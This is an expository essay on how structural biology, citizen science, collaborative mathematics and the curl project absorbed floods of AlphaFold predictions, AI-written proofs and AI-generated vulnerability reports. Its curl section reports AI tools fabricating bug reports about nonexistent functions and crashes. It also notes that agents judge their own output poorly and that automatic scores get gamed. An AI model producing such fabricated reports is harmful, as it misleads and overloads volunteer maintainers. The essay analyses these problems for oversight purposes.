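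Few laboratories could afford a large computer, so universities and companies set up computing centers with specialist staff. MIT's center shared an IBM 704 with other New England colleges and with IBM. Users handed in a deck of cards and often waited hours, or until the next day, for the results. A typing mistake could therefore delay the results by a day, even if the calculation took only a few minutes.

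Some of the specialists had once been human computers. ENIAC's first six programmers were women who had calculated artillery tables for the Army. One of them, Jean Bartik, later led a team of contractors that helped convert the machine for the Monte Carlo work. Ida Rhodes of the Mathematical Tables Project designed an early programming language, and Dorothy Vaughan, who had supervised human computers at the laboratory in Virginia that became part of NASA, learned FORTRAN and taught it to her colleagues. These women already knew how to break a calculation into steps and check it, which was much of what programming required. But people who had only added or subtracted on someone else's worksheet had learned much less of this, and there were probably too few new jobs for all of them anyway.

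### A computer for the laboratory bench

Biologists and medical researchers generally took up computers later than physicists did. Few had equations that they needed a faster machine to solve. Many recorded continuous electrical signals, such as those from the brain or heart, which somebody had to convert into numbers before a digital computer could use them. Computing centers were also little help to researchers who needed to see results while an animal experiment was still under way.

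Wesley Clark and Charles Molnar designed the LINC at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for these researchers. It was small enough to stand in an ordinary laboratory, took signals directly from instruments, and showed the results on a screen during the experiment. In 1962 its designers connected it to equipment recording from a cat's brain, and it picked out responses that the researcher had been unable to analyze. A commercial version cost about $44,000, compared with nearly $3 million for a large IBM machine.

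In the summer of 1963, researchers from about a dozen laboratories went to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they assembled their own LINCs from kits and learned to program them before taking them home. This training gave each laboratory someone who understood the machine well enough to repair it and adapt it to new experiments. It also limited how fast the LINC could spread, and only about 50 of the original design were built.

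### Did laboratories have to be redesigned, like factories?

In 1990 the economist Paul David compared computers with electric motors to explain why computers had so far done little for economic productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through heavy overhead shafts and belts. Many factories that adopted electricity kept the shafts and belts and used a motor to turn each section of shaft. The larger gains came when factories put a motor on each machine. They could then move to lighter, single-story buildings, place the machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others.

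David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing output relative to labor and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80% in the same decade. The delay was partly reasonable, because replacing a working factory was expensive. Factory redesign was only part of the cause of the faster growth. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and wages had risen sharply, which gave firms a reason to hire more carefully and keep experienced workers.

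Biomedicine fits David's argument fairly well. A computing center was a little like the central steam engine, and the LINC was like a motor on a single machine. Los Alamos fits less well, because its physicists already had a problem, a method and people who wanted the answer, so they benefited within two years of making a plan, though the team still rebuilt the computer and reorganized how it handled cards. Berkeley redesigned its work from end to end, but in about four years instead of several decades. Alvarez planned the chamber, the measuring machines and the programs together, and the government paid for a new installation, so the group did not have to wait for old equipment to wear out.

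Nobody has productivity figures for these laboratories like the ones David and Wright had for factories, so the delays are easier to compare than the size of the gains. The four cases are also unusually favorable, since Kendrew and Alvarez won Nobel Prizes and all four groups could use some of the world's fastest computers. An ordinary laboratory probably took longer, as most crystallographers did after Kendrew showed what a computer could do.

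## How did structural biology absorb AlphaFold's predictions?

By 2020 crystallographers worked much faster than Kendrew had in the 1950s, but a single protein structure could still take months or years. In July 2021, Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) released about 365,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, free to everyone, along with the program's code. A year later the collection had grown to more than 200 million structures.

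A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain is typically several hundred amino acids long and folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can attach to and what it does in a cell. A protein structure is a list of the positions of the protein's atoms. Biologists use structures to work out how proteins function, and drug designers use them to look for molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein's surface.

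### Before the predictions

To determine a structure by experiment, a laboratory must first produce and purify the protein. It can then grow crystals and record how they scatter X-rays, as Kendrew did, or use cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which freezes many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and combines pictures of them. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) puts the cost of one structure at roughly $100,000 to $300,000. Many attempts fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, which ran from 2000 to 2017, streamlined the work but still obtained structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected.

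Finding the order of a protein's amino acids is much cheaper than determining its structure, because biologists can read the order from DNA. Databases therefore contain hundreds of millions of sequences, but experimenters have determined only about 130,000 distinct structures (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Before AlphaFold, experimentally determined structures covered just 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

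AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species to find pairs of amino acids that tend to change together, which suggests that they touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on about 170,000 experimental structures then uses this information to predict the atoms' positions.

The table shows how the database of predictions grew, using figures from Hill and Stein and from EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*.

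| Date | Predicted structures |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 365,000 |
| December 2021 | about 925,000 |
| July 2022 | more than 200 million |
| October 2025 | 241 million |

The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, has about 250,000 entries, so predictions now outnumber experimental structures by nearly a thousand to one.

### What was ready beforehand

Structural biologists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank since the 1970s, and since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish. The archive gave DeepMind a large set of training examples in a common form. EMBL-EBI offered AlphaFold's predictions in the archive's file formats, so biologists could open them with software they already had.

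The field also had an agreed way to test predictions. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have given competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet released. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, laboratories can offer a structure by ticking a box when they deposit it.

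CASP's main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close enough to their experimental positions. Assessors had long considered a prediction that scored 90 to be as accurate as an experiment. Through 2016, the winners' average scores rarely exceeded 40. The first version of AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in November 2020. Biologists therefore had strong evidence of AlphaFold 2's accuracy eight months before they received its predictions. They also had no reason to suspect that DeepMind had seen the experimental structures in advance.

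### Deciding which parts to trust

A high average score does not tell a biologist whether one particular prediction is right. AlphaFold therefore supplies two estimates of its own accuracy:

- **pLDDT** (predicted local distance difference test) rates each amino acid from 0 to 100 according to how accurately AlphaFold expects to have placed it relative to its surroundings. Above 90 means very high confidence, and below 70 means low confidence.
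- **Predicted aligned error** covers pairs of amino acids. It estimates how far off one would be, in ångströms, if the prediction and the true structure were lined up at the other. Users check it to see whether AlphaFold knows how separate parts of a protein fit together.

Suppose a biologist looks up a protein with two compact parts, each with pLDDT scores above 90, joined by a flexible link that scores 45. In the predicted structure, the parts sit side by side with a groove between them that looks like a good place for a drug to bind. The predicted aligned error is about 2 Å within each part but 25 Å between them. The biologist can reasonably use the shape of either part, for instance to choose which amino acid to alter in an experiment. But the groove may not exist, because the predicted position of one part relative to the other is very uncertain.

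Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested how far biologists should rely on pLDDT. They took X-ray data for 102 recent crystal structures and calculated electron density maps without using the published structures, so that mistakes in those structures would not count against AlphaFold. The published structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. They also measured the distance between each amino acid's predicted and published positions.

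| pLDDT | Median error | Share with an error over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score is useful for sorting predictions, since large errors become much more common as it falls. But even an amino acid with a very high score has a 10% chance of a large error. If a drug touches 15 such amino acids and their errors are independent, the chance that AlphaFold placed all of them within 2 Å is only 21%. The real chance is probably higher, because errors tend to occur together, but a drug designer would still want to check the structure by experiment.

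The sample was also favorable to AlphaFold. About 86% of its amino acids scored above 90, compared with 36% in human proteins generally. But many of the low-scoring stretches in human proteins have no fixed shape, so an experiment might not have found one either.

### A starting point for experiments

Crystallographers still face Kendrew's problem of finding the phases. Most now solve it by molecular replacement, which starts with a guess at the protein's structure and corrects it to fit the X-ray data. Before 2021, that guess usually had to come from the solved structure of a similar protein, but now an AlphaFold prediction can be used instead.

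The two main software packages for crystallography, CCP4 and PHENIX, soon made this easier. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, both can convert pLDDT into the measure of uncertainty their programs already used. PHENIX can also trim a prediction and split it into its compact parts, so a mistake in how the parts fit together does less harm.

Hill and Stein used Protein Data Bank records to trace the change. Before AlphaFold, crystallographers used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar known structure than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. When researchers reported a starting model for a protein without a similar known structure, the model came from AlphaFold more than half the time.

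People outside structural biology could also look up predicted structures on the database's website. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site has had about 4.5 million users. In September 2024 EMBL-EBI added Foldseek to it, a fast search tool that finds proteins with similar shapes even when their sequences have little in common. If a sequence was not in the database, they could run a prediction in a web browser with ColabFold.

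Hill and Stein describe how AlphaFold helped one laboratory. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's group knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilization, but not how Bouncer recognizes sperm. AlphaFold's structure for Tmem81, a protein with no previously known role in reproduction, led the group to suspect that Tmem81 joined two other sperm proteins to form a complex that Bouncer could recognize. The group then confirmed this with experiments.

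### More research, or different research?

The predictions do not seem to have replaced experiments. Hill and Stein found that researchers deposited experimental structures at about the same rate after July 2021 as before. Researchers had collected the data for over 60% of the latest structures after AlphaFold's release, so they were not just finishing old projects. Experiments can provide details that predictions lack, but Hill and Stein also point out that expert crystallographers may prefer to continue the work they know.

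AlphaFold's clearest effect was on research that uses protein structures. Hill and Stein followed papers on about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that reported new structures. Their comparison group was proteins that already had an experimental structure, because AlphaFold added little information about these. Research on the other proteins rose 16% to 25% relative to this group, and 35% to 40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, which makes AlphaFold a likely cause.

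*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology. AlphaFold's users deposited 45% to 49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the methods and the report. The higher rate of deposits is hard to reconcile with the steady total that Hill and Stein found, unless other researchers deposited less. Part of the difference may be due to productive researchers adopting AlphaFold sooner, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge they cannot rule out.

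Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold led experimenters toward unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicted with high confidence. They estimate that high-confidence prediction of a whole protein increased deposits of experimental structures by 41%, but the growth came from further work on proteins that already had an experimental structure. The number of proteins getting their first structure did not increase, and those first structures tended to be closer to known ones. Structures with entirely new folds became less common. Mohnen and Gans worry that this will leave later AI systems with less varied training data.

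Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from 245,396 experimental structures. Before AlphaFold, the share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among papers that cited AlphaFold.

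These findings conflict less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues count a protein as novel if no solved structure shares at least roughly 70% of its sequence. A protein that shares half its sequence with a known structure would therefore be novel by their definition but fairly close to existing knowledge by Mohnen and Gans's. Sun and colleagues also found that a decline ended, which is compatible with no increase in first structures. AlphaFold may have helped experimenters move moderately beyond what they knew, but not much further. The trend might also have leveled off without AlphaFold, since a share cannot keep falling at the same rate forever.

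### What took longer

Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one shape. CASP made predicting sets of shapes a major area of expansion for its 2026 contest. AlphaFold 2 also left out drugs, metal ions and most other molecules a protein might bind. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can include them, but predicting how they bind remained difficult. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company founded by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, reported that its newer system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how proteins bind small molecules.

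Explaining the effects of mutations was another gap. A change to one amino acid can cause disease, and working out why may require more precise atomic positions than AlphaFold provides. In September 2023, two years after the AlphaFold database opened, EMBL-EBI announced separate predictions of which genetic variants are harmful.

Drug development has changed even more slowly. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, an early step in finding a drug. They found no relative increase through 2024 for proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed, although the estimate is imprecise and companies keep many tests private.

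Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that researchers first need to learn what the newly predicted proteins do and whether they matter in a disease. They doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins worth targeting, because an American research program estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Even once researchers understand a protein's role, developing a drug takes years. Scientists reported the structure of an important HIV protein in 1989, and the first drug to target it was approved in 1995, which was unusually fast. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs was still preparing its first drugs for clinical trials.

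The predictions also needed maintenance. Biologists regularly correct the sequences that AlphaFold's predictions depend on, and for several years the database did not keep up. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human structures conflicted with the current sequences. The update in October 2025 added about 66 million entries and removed 39 million. An AI laboratory that stores millions of results will likewise need somebody to update them when it discovers errors in the underlying data.

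### Was structural biology a special case?

Structural biology had unusually good conditions for absorbing a surge of predictions. Every prediction came in the same form, biologists already knew how to use a structure, and experiments could show whether a prediction was right. Confidence scores also let people discard weak predictions without studying them. EMBL-EBI, DeepMind and their partners predicted 30 million protein complexes but at first added only 1.7 million high-confidence ones to the database, according to Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database*.

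AI research agents will produce much more varied results than AlphaFold did, including training methods, software and arguments about what developers should aim for. No common score covers all of these, and agents may be poor judges of their own work. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well general-purpose coding agents could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult the shared databases and much worse when they could not. They did barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

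Laboratories could still create some of these conditions. For example, an AI laboratory could run its own version of CASP by keeping the results of some finished experiments secret and asking agents to predict them. This would show how often the agents were right and whether their stated confidence matched their accuracy, at least for experiments of that kind. It would help much less with conceptual alignment research, where there may be no experimental result to withhold.

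## How do mathematics and science use thousands of contributors?

All of AlphaFold's predictions came from one program, whose accuracy CASP had measured before biologists relied on it. An open project with thousands of contributors cannot test each contributor beforehand, and some will be careless or mistaken. Its organizers need a way to identify good contributions without knowing much about who made them.

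### Forty opinions on each galaxy

Astronomers sort galaxies by shape because a galaxy's shape is related to how and when its stars formed. By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly a million galaxies, and people still judged shapes better than software did. Kevin Schawinski, a graduate student at Oxford, classified about 50,000 by eye in a week. That July, Schawinski, Chris Lintott and colleagues put the pictures on a website called Galaxy Zoo and asked the public whether each galaxy was a spiral, an elliptical (a smooth ball without arms) or something else.

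More than 100,000 volunteers made over 40 million classifications of galaxies, or around 40 for each galaxy, according to *Galaxy Zoo 1* (2010). Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues gave more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority, and the results were consistent with those of professional astronomers who had classified some of the same galaxies (*Galaxy Zoo*, 2008). A second project asked about finer details, such as the number of spiral arms. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies.

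Repeated votes help because different people make different mistakes. Suppose each volunteer has a 70% chance of classifying a galaxy correctly. A majority of three volunteers is right if all three are right (0.7³, or 34%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44%), for a total of 78%. The last column of the table instead assumes that one galaxy in ten is so misleading that only 30% of volunteers classify it correctly.

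| Votes per galaxy | Majority right, no misleading galaxies | Majority right, a tenth misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% |
| 11 | 92% | 84% |
| 41 | 99.6% | 90% |

With misleading galaxies in the sample, which most volunteers misclassify, accuracy can never pass 90%, because extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong about them. The size of the majority doesn't help identify these galaxies, since 41 volunteers split about 29 to 12 on average for misleading and ordinary galaxies alike. Giving more weight to people who agree with the majority can lower accuracy further, because it gives less weight to the minority who classify the misleading galaxies correctly. Copies of one AI model that vote on a result could fail in the same way.

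Galaxy Zoo's volunteers shared some mistakes. They recorded more counterclockwise spirals than clockwise ones, which would have been surprising if the excess were real. The astronomers then showed them mirror images of some of the galaxies. A real excess would have produced more clockwise spirals in the mirror images, but the volunteers still reported more counterclockwise ones. Faint spiral arms also blur in pictures of distant galaxies, so everyone tends to see a smooth ball. Comparing the volunteers with experts would not reveal this error, because the experts looked at the same pictures, so the astronomers estimated it from nearby galaxies of similar size and brightness.

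Volunteers could also report things they hadn't been asked to look for. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, asked on the project's forum about a blue smudge near one galaxy. The smudge turned out to be an enormous cloud of glowing gas. Berkeley's scanners, who looked for known kinds of particle tracks, might have passed over something equally odd.

### Scoring proteins automatically

Voting works well for short questions that most people can answer, but much less well for a problem that only one volunteer in a thousand can solve, because the other 999 would outvote that person. Foldit, a computer game that the University of Washington released in 2008, used a score instead. Players pull and twist a model of a protein, and the game gives higher scores to shapes with lower estimated energy, since proteins usually settle into a low-energy shape. Researchers can look at only the highest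 scores, so thousands of poor attempts take up very little of their time.

In 2011, players of the protein-folding game Foldit worked on an enzyme from a monkey virus whose structure crystallographers had failed to solve for more than a decade. Within three weeks they produced models good enough for molecular replacement, a technique that uses an approximate model to work out a structure from X-ray data. Crystallographers now often use an AlphaFold prediction as the starting model. The players used the game's score to find promising models, but researchers used the X-ray data to confirm that they were right.

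The score was less reliable when players began designing new proteins. Some early designs scored well but looked unlike anything that would fold in a cell, and the developers repeatedly changed the rules to discourage them. The researchers made 146 of the players' designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded into stable proteins. A laboratory that ranks AI agents' proposals by an automatic score would also need to test some of the top-ranked proposals by another method.

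### A theorem in the comments

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on a blog whether a large group could solve a mathematical problem together in the comments. The first Polymath project, as Gowers called it, looked for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Imagine a tic-tac-toe board that is three squares wide but has many dimensions instead of two. Someone marks a fixed share of the squares, say 1%, and tries to avoid completing a line. The theorem says that this is impossible once the board has enough dimensions, however small the share. (It also holds for wider boards, and it counts only certain kinds of line.)

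Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson proved the theorem in 1991, but their advanced methods gave no estimate of how many dimensions were enough. The Polymath group found a more elementary proof that gave one. After 37 days, in which 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments, Gowers announced that the group had probably succeeded.

Gowers had hoped for a much larger group, but a handful of experienced mathematicians did most of the work. One reason is probably that the comments came to about 170,000 words. A newcomer arriving at the end would have needed 14 hours to read them at 200 words a minute, and mathematics takes much longer to read than ordinary prose. A larger group would have run into the communication problem behind Brooks's law, since each new member adds to what everyone else has to read. Moderators also had to review the contributions and fit them together. *The Equational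 Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) says this could not have worked for a project with millions of statements to check.

### Twenty-two million yes-or-no questions

Terence Tao, a mathematician who worked on the first Polymath project, launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024. Tao's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* describes both projects as ways for people to collaborate on problems that may be less deep than mathematicians' usual ones but are still interesting.

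The project studied laws about an operation that combines two things into one, as addition does. Under the commutative law, the order doesn't matter, so x ◇ y = y ◇ x. Under the associative law, the grouping doesn't matter, so x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. For every pair, the project tried to determine whether an operation that obeys the first law must also obey the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

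Showing that one algebraic law implies another requires a proof, but a single counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. For example, averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative, because averaging 0 with 4 and then the result with 8 gives 5, while averaging 0 with the average of 4 and 8 gives 3. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law.

The answer was "yes" for about 37% of the pairs. Participants could deduce some answers from others, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. With this and a similar shortcut, they needed Lean proofs of only 10,657 positive answers and 586,925 negative ones. A search through every operation on up to four objects took 165 hours of processor time and found 524 operations that together settled 96% of the negative answers.

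The remaining questions took much longer. Participants had proved all the positive answers by mid-October 2024 and had at least informal arguments for all the negative ones by late November. They finished the Lean proofs on April 14, 2025, less than seven months after the launch. Perhaps two dozen of the negative answers needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

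### Accepting work from strangers

More than fifty people contributed, and many did not know each other. In an earlier project, Tao had kept track by hand of who was working on what. This time the organizers posted tasks on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone could claim one by leaving a comment. Software let only one person hold each task at a time. When a contributor submitted a proof, the system automatically ran Lean on it and used other programs to guard against tricks and bugs. A maintainer then reviewed the submission before adding it to the project.

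Lean checked every step of a contributor's proof, so maintainers did not need to trust the contributor's mathematical judgment. Some contributors had no graduate training in mathematics, and the project's paper lists no institution for seven of its 34 authors. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians especially love being able to work with people they have never met.

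But the project needed people who understood all of it. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers to the senior scientists on a large experiment. The maintainers wrote tasks, helped people who were stuck, and reviewed the definitions that all the proofs relied on. The project started with too few maintainers, and some poor early decisions became hard to undo. For example, participants developed a theory that Lean's mathematical library already contained.

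Automated provers, programs that search for proofs themselves, did much of the work in the Equational Theories Project. Participants trusted these programs' answers only after converting them into Lean. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (Janota, 2025) reports that one prover, Vampire, later proved every positive answer by itself and found most of the negative ones. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Janota wrote that Vampire left only 1,030 of about 22 million questions unanswered, though many of its negative answers were hard to convert into Lean. The project might therefore have needed far fewer people if its members had known more about provers at the start. Language models were little help with the difficult cases at the time.

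Participants also trained a small neural network to predict the answers, and it was right 99.7% of the time. That accuracy would be excellent for classifying galaxies, but here it left about 66,000 wrong answers, and without the proofs nobody would have known which they were.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make partial progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI said almost every result came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

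Mathematicians thus had to decide, as open projects do, what to accept from a contributor they could not question, and they had less help than those projects. In the Equational Theories Project, people designed the whole project before anyone started on the parts, and a contribution counted only once it had a Lean proof. OpenAI's manuscripts covered most areas of mathematics, and only about 45% came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

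OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, which would probably have caught the mistake. This is a low withdrawal rate, but it reflects only errors found within a day, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more errors were likely.

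Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to OpenAI's solutions. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, thought the write-ups varied wildly in quality and expected that checking and digesting the proofs for those problems would take months. He also objected that OpenAI had not named authors, submitted the work to journals or explained how it chose the problems. Others were more enthusiastic. Roman Sauer recognized one of his favorite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and called those solutions deeply creative.

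In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew the method or the failure rate. OpenAI did say that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on about 9% of them. The complaint about method is stronger, since Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts.

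### Is it the right theorem?

Supplying the missing Lean code has become much easier. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Tao's blog, that people needed about 20 work-years to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Running such a proof can still be difficult. According to Xena, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and the job required a machine with 96 processor cores borrowed from Anthropic.

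Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to decide whether this is the statement mathematicians meant. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose somebody's definition of a prime number included every odd number. Lean would then accept a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open conjecture, because every such number is 1 plus an odd number.

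A mathematician can check the statement of a simple law about one operation in seconds, but other statements may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem says, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because a wrong entry in the list of groups would usually make the theorem false.

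Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the main result. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only an intermediate result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw that a manuscript came with Lean code could easily assume that the code verified the main result.

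Lean can also have bugs that let a false proof through, and its developers had to deal with one in 2026. Running a second, independently written checker reduces this risk as long as the two programs don't share the bug, but it doesn't help if the formal statement being proved fails to express the intended claim. Alignment researchers would have particular trouble writing correct statements, since nobody knows how to write "this model is honest" in Lean. They could use Lean for narrower claims, such as that a program never lets an agent write to a protected file.

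### What is the result worth to people?

A proof checker cannot assess a theorem's importance. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. This is a weak objection to the results themselves, because mathematicians had spent years trying to solve many of the problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the objection to asking the self-taught mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted all those new identities. Wilton's related worry is harder to dismiss. Open problems give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and a sudden release of solutions uses up many of them at once.

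Aaronson expects the new ideas to lead to practical uses once the relevant mathematicians understand them, unless people leave that work to AI as well. This makes human understanding a bottleneck that more proofs will not relieve. Rushed formal proofs may not help much either. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal code, but warn that rushing it could do lasting damage.

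People can also learn less when they get the answer first. While working on one law in the Equational Theories Project, participants developed a detailed theory of how expressions behave under that law, similar to the way whole numbers factor into primes. Somebody later found small counterexamples that settled the same questions without the theory. Bolan and colleagues say that if the counterexamples had come first, nobody would have found the theory.

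## What happens when submissions outgrow reviewers?

Lean checked the proofs that strangers sent to the Equational Theories Project, but most open-source software projects have no check as reliable, because a program can pass all its tests and still contain a security flaw. These projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes to it, called pull requests. The people who run a project, called maintainers, review the pull requests, answer bug reports, fix flaws and prepare releases.

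To review a change, a maintainer has to work out what it does, whether the project needs it and whether it will break something else. If maintainers accept the change, they also have to look after the new code, often long after the contributor has left. Someone with an AI agent can produce a change in minutes without understanding it, so the reviewer has to work out what it does without the contributor's help.

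*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an extreme example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to assess them, which would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

Few people do this work, even for widely used software. Daniel Stenberg's project, curl, transfers data over the internet and has many billions of installations. Stenberg reported in his weekly email of November 21, 2026 that more than 200 people had contributed code to it that year, but only fourteen had contributed ten or more changes. Mbed TLS, a library that curl can use to encrypt connections, will lose its current maintainers in April 2027. In his weekly email of October 16, 2026, Stenberg doubted that a new team would appear in time.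 If none does, curl may stop supporting the library.

### From invented flaws to real ones

In September 2025, curl's security team had seven members and received three or four reports of possible vulnerabilities a week. Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report could take from hours to several days and usually involved several team members. Most reports did not describe a real security problem. Some were made up by AI and described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened.

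The curl project tried several ways to discourage these reports, according to the Linux news site LWN. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities.

It also moved its reporting system from HackerOne, a specialist website, to GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026) describes this as a mistake, partly because the team could not label reports, discuss them privately among themselves or publish the invalid ones. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

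Almost all the invented reports then disappeared, but the total number rose. By April the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share that described real vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before the AI flood. Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI models were also improving, so we cannot tell how much the new policy changed the quality. The rise in volume suggests that many people were not reporting for the money.

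Better reports take longer to assess because the team cannot dismiss them at a glance. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. For several days in October, about ten new reports arrived each day. If each report takes six hours of work in total, one a day amounts to 42 hours a week, or about one full-time job, and ten a day would need more than ten full-time people.

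Curl's maintainers cannot ignore reports just because AI helped write them. Stenberg (2026) points out in *ignore the slop* that this would leave users exposed to real flaws. The maintainers also cannot dismiss all minor vulnerabilities. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue, and if curl refuses to assign one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will assign it.

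On October 26, 2026, the curl project began handling vulnerability reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them and check the fixes. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. The project accepts that attackers get slightly more time to exploit these flaws because the flaws are minor. The policy lets more people share the work, though it does not reduce the work per report.

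### Forty-five findings in one email

The new system soon had to handle 45 reported vulnerabilities at once. The project had enrolled in a program in which Anthropic scans important open-source code, and the reports arrived in a single email on November 5. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what the maintainers concluded.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
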